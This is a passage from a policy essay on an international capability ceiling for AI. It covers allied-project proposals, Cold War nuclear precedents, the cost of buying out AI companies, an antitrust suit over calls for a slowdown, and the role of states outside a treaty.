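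Countries can cooperate on safety before they agree on anything harder. Rendall and colleagues note that during the Cold War the United States gave the Soviet Union information about permissive action links, which prevent unauthorised people from using nuclear weapons. The United States wanted to prevent a Soviet accident. For the same reason, a country that found a reliable way to align AI would gain by telling its rivals, though it might hesitate if the method also made models more capable.

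### MacAskill's inducements and threats

MacAskill, writing for Forethought, has the most detailed plan for getting the United States to join an international project, though the project he proposes is limited to allies and has no capability ceiling. He suggests that other democracies first form a coalition so that they can bargain together. They could offer to share the costs and let the project buy the newest chips before anyone else. They could also persuade the chipmaker TSMC and ASML, the Dutch company that makes the most advanced chipmaking machines, to expand production. A joint project might also attract scientists, including Americans, who would not want to help one government dominate the world.

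The coalition could also threaten the United States. Its members might withhold chips or chipmaking machines, sell them to China instead, close their markets to American AI, or forbid their citizens to work on American projects. They could start a rival programme, which he calls an "Airbus for AGI" after the European aircraft maker, and threaten to cut corners on safety or sell its model weights to China. At the extreme, some countries might threaten cyberattacks, strikes on data centres, or war.

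Some of these threats would hurt the countries making them, and others would take years to work. Even if the Netherlands stopped exporting chipmaking machines immediately, American data centres would keep running on the chips they already had. The threats to cut corners or arm China would also increase the danger that the project is supposed to reduce. MacAskill replies that weak threats may be enough because he asks so little of the United States, which would still control most decisions. That is a fair defence of his plan, but under a capability ceiling the United States would have to give up building superintelligence, and a threat to close the Dutch or Japanese market seems too weak to persuade it to do that.

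He thinks a joint project is more likely if American leaders come to believe that an intelligence explosion is possible, for example that algorithms could become 100,000 times more efficient within a year. Other countries would then fear losing all their power and might carry out threats that now seem absurd. But the same belief would make winning look more valuable to Americans. The belief would favour a ceiling only if they also doubted they could control what they built.

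If the United States would otherwise build AGI alone, US allies have a reason to join, because even a small share of the votes and profits is better than none. China has less reason, because it could still hope to build AGI itself. In 1946, a physicist advising the Soviet delegation predicted that any international nuclear authority would probably be American in practice. A Chinese adviser could make the same prediction about MacAskill's project, in which the United States would hold 52% of the votes.

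### Monopoly or non-proliferation

Nicholas Emery-Xu, Richard Jordan and Robert Trager compared ways to govern AI in *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* (2025). They concluded that non-proliferation combined with norms of use is the only multilateral arrangement for powerful military technologies with a strong historical precedent. Under this arrangement, states keep a technology from spreading and agree on how those who have it may use it. An international monopoly has no comparable precedent.

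Non-proliferation is easier to negotiate because it lets the leading countries keep what they have. The United States would not have signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty if it had been required to give up its arsenal first. For the same reason, non-proliferation alone cannot provide a capability ceiling. It limits how many countries have a dangerous technology, but if the main danger is an AI that nobody can control, the limit that matters is on how far the leading countries develop it. An allied project exempt from the ceiling would be closer to non-proliferation, with several countries sharing the exemption. Arms control between equals, in which each side limits itself because the other does, is a better model for a ceiling.

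*The failed plan to centralize the world's nukes (2026)*, a blog post on the Baruch Plan, similarly concludes that targeted enforcement may be far more feasible than one powerful monopoly. The history after 1946 partly supports this. States eventually accepted inspections much weaker than those Baruch proposed, and these still slowed the spread of the bomb, but they did not stop the two superpowers from building thousands of warheads. Supporters of a ceiling can therefore use similar inspections, but they also need a separate agreement between the leaders in AI.

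### What it would cost to absorb the companies

In 1946 the American government owned the factories that made its bombs, but the mines were mostly private. Mining executives lobbied Baruch against international ownership of the mines, and he dropped the idea. Private companies now own almost everything an AI project would need, so they would have far more influence over the terms than the mining companies had.

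They would also be expensive to buy. Anthropic took in $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, about 12 times as much as a year earlier, and had promised to spend about $895 billion, mostly on computing and infrastructure, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026). OpenAI reportedly took in $10 billion in the same quarter and had an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion (The Next Web, *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*, 2026). If governments paid ten times the two companies' annual revenue at that rate, they would need

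4 × ($17 billion + $10 billion) × 10 = $1.08 trillion

This is about as much as MacAskill expects the largest training run to cost by the end of the decade, and it leaves out Google, Meta and every Chinese company. The multiple is only a guess, and investors might demand more. Waiting could also raise the price. Anthropic's revenue grew by about 47% from the second quarter to the third, and four quarters of such growth would make the company nearly five times as expensive.

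The spending commitments might be a bigger problem than the price. A project that took over Anthropic would inherit contracts for computers that the company had ordered expecting rapid growth. A project exempt from the ceiling could use those computers for larger training runs, but one bound by it would have to use most of them to serve customers, resell the capacity, or pay to cancel the contracts. Chipmakers and data centre owners who were counting on the money would therefore have reason to oppose a ceiling too.

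Governments do not have to buy whole companies. MacAskill proposes hiring them as contractors and paying for larger training runs than they could afford alone, which they might welcome. That offer suits a project exempt from the ceiling. A project bound by the ceiling could offer companies the right to build products on its models, or governments could ban frontier development above the ceiling but otherwise leave the companies alone. Under such a ban, the companies could keep selling their existing models, so their owners would have a weaker claim to compensation. MAGIC's cap of 10^24 FLOP would end nearly all of their model development, and compensating them for that might cost almost as much as buying them.

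### What the executives say about slowing down

The companies' leaders disagree about whether and how to slow down. Amodei has delayed a model and asked the American government for a narrow exemption from antitrust law so that companies can discuss safety. Altman has said that safety work does not need to wait for an exemption, and his proposal with Brockman calls for shared limits but keeps competition between companies. Rendall and colleagues report that Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, wrote in August 2026 of the importance of "actions that accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals".

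Amodei and Altman might accept a ceiling that also bound their competitors, because neither would lose ground to the other. An exclusive project would be harder to accept, since both would have to give up control of their companies' main work. Statements in favour of slowing down are therefore better evidence of support for a common limit than for a merger. A ceiling might also protect companies close to the frontier from being overtaken, so governments should not let the leading companies choose its level by themselves.

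### The antitrust suit

On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, accusing the companies' leaders of colluding through their public support for slower development (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026). American antitrust law forbids competitors to agree to restrict what they sell, even with good intentions. The subscribers will normally have to show that the companies made an agreement, since executives can reach the same opinion independently.

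Even a weak antitrust case can discourage companies from cooperating. A pact to train no model above a certain log-perplexity would look much more like an illegal agreement than a series of speeches does. Brundage's gradual merger, in which companies pool more and more of their compute, would raise the same problem at an early stage. A formal exemption may be hard to get. When the US Chamber of Commerce asked antitrust experts about one in November, most opposed it but welcomed guidance from regulators.

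A ceiling set by law would largely avoid the antitrust problem, because a company that obeys a legal limit is not conspiring with its competitors. Congress could also authorise a joint project, as it did in 1962 when it created Comsat to take part in a global satellite system. Antitrust law is therefore a serious obstacle to a project that companies start themselves, but a much smaller one to a project that governments create. Congress would still have to decide who controls the prices charged by the only laboratory allowed to work at the frontier.

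### Who would be left outside

An allied project would be easier to start, but it would leave out China, the country best able to exceed the ceiling. China has roughly 15% of the world's AI compute. If that means 15% of the 20.2 million frontier chips counted in 2026, it has about 3 million, which could together complete a run of 10^27 FLOP in ten days. If an allied project stopped at today's American level, China could pass it in a little over seven months. The project would then have to abandon its ceiling, accept second place, or try to stop China by force.

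The United States faced a similar choice while it alone had the bomb. Several American generals wanted to attack before the Soviet Union could build its own, and the philosopher Bertrand Russell, a well-known pacifist, argued for threatening war. Zaidi and Dafoe say Truman did not attack partly because the public was tired of war, intelligence about targets was poor and the United States had only 13 bombs at the end of 1947. China already has nuclear weapons, so attacking its data centres would be far more dangerous.

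A ceiling agreed by the United States and China would cover about 90% of the world's AI compute. The rest is spread over many countries, but the European Union's 5% alone would be about a million chips, enough to complete the same training run in a month. The EU would first have to bring those chips together and find enough people who knew how to use them, and inspectors would have a good chance of noticing. The EU could also sign the treaty, and Belfield's proposal to sell advanced chips only to countries with certified regulation would put pressure on states that refused. That pressure would work much better on them than on China, which makes its own chips.

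Outsiders can undermine an agreement even before they exceed its limit. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a state may sometimes leave a treaty if circumstances change fundamentally in a way that nobody foresaw. Members of an allied treaty would struggle to argue that Chinese progress was unforeseen, so they would want a withdrawal clause like Finke's. Chinese progress could then give them grounds to withdraw within months.

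A deal between the United States and China could fail if it ignored American allies. In late 1945 the American secretary of state, James Byrnes, offended Britain and France by bargaining directly with the Soviet Union over atomic energy. Today the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan supply machines, materials and chips that both powers need, and inspectors would want the factories' records to find out where new chips go. The two governments could negotiate the level of the ceiling between themselves, but these suppliers would need to sign before the deal took effect.
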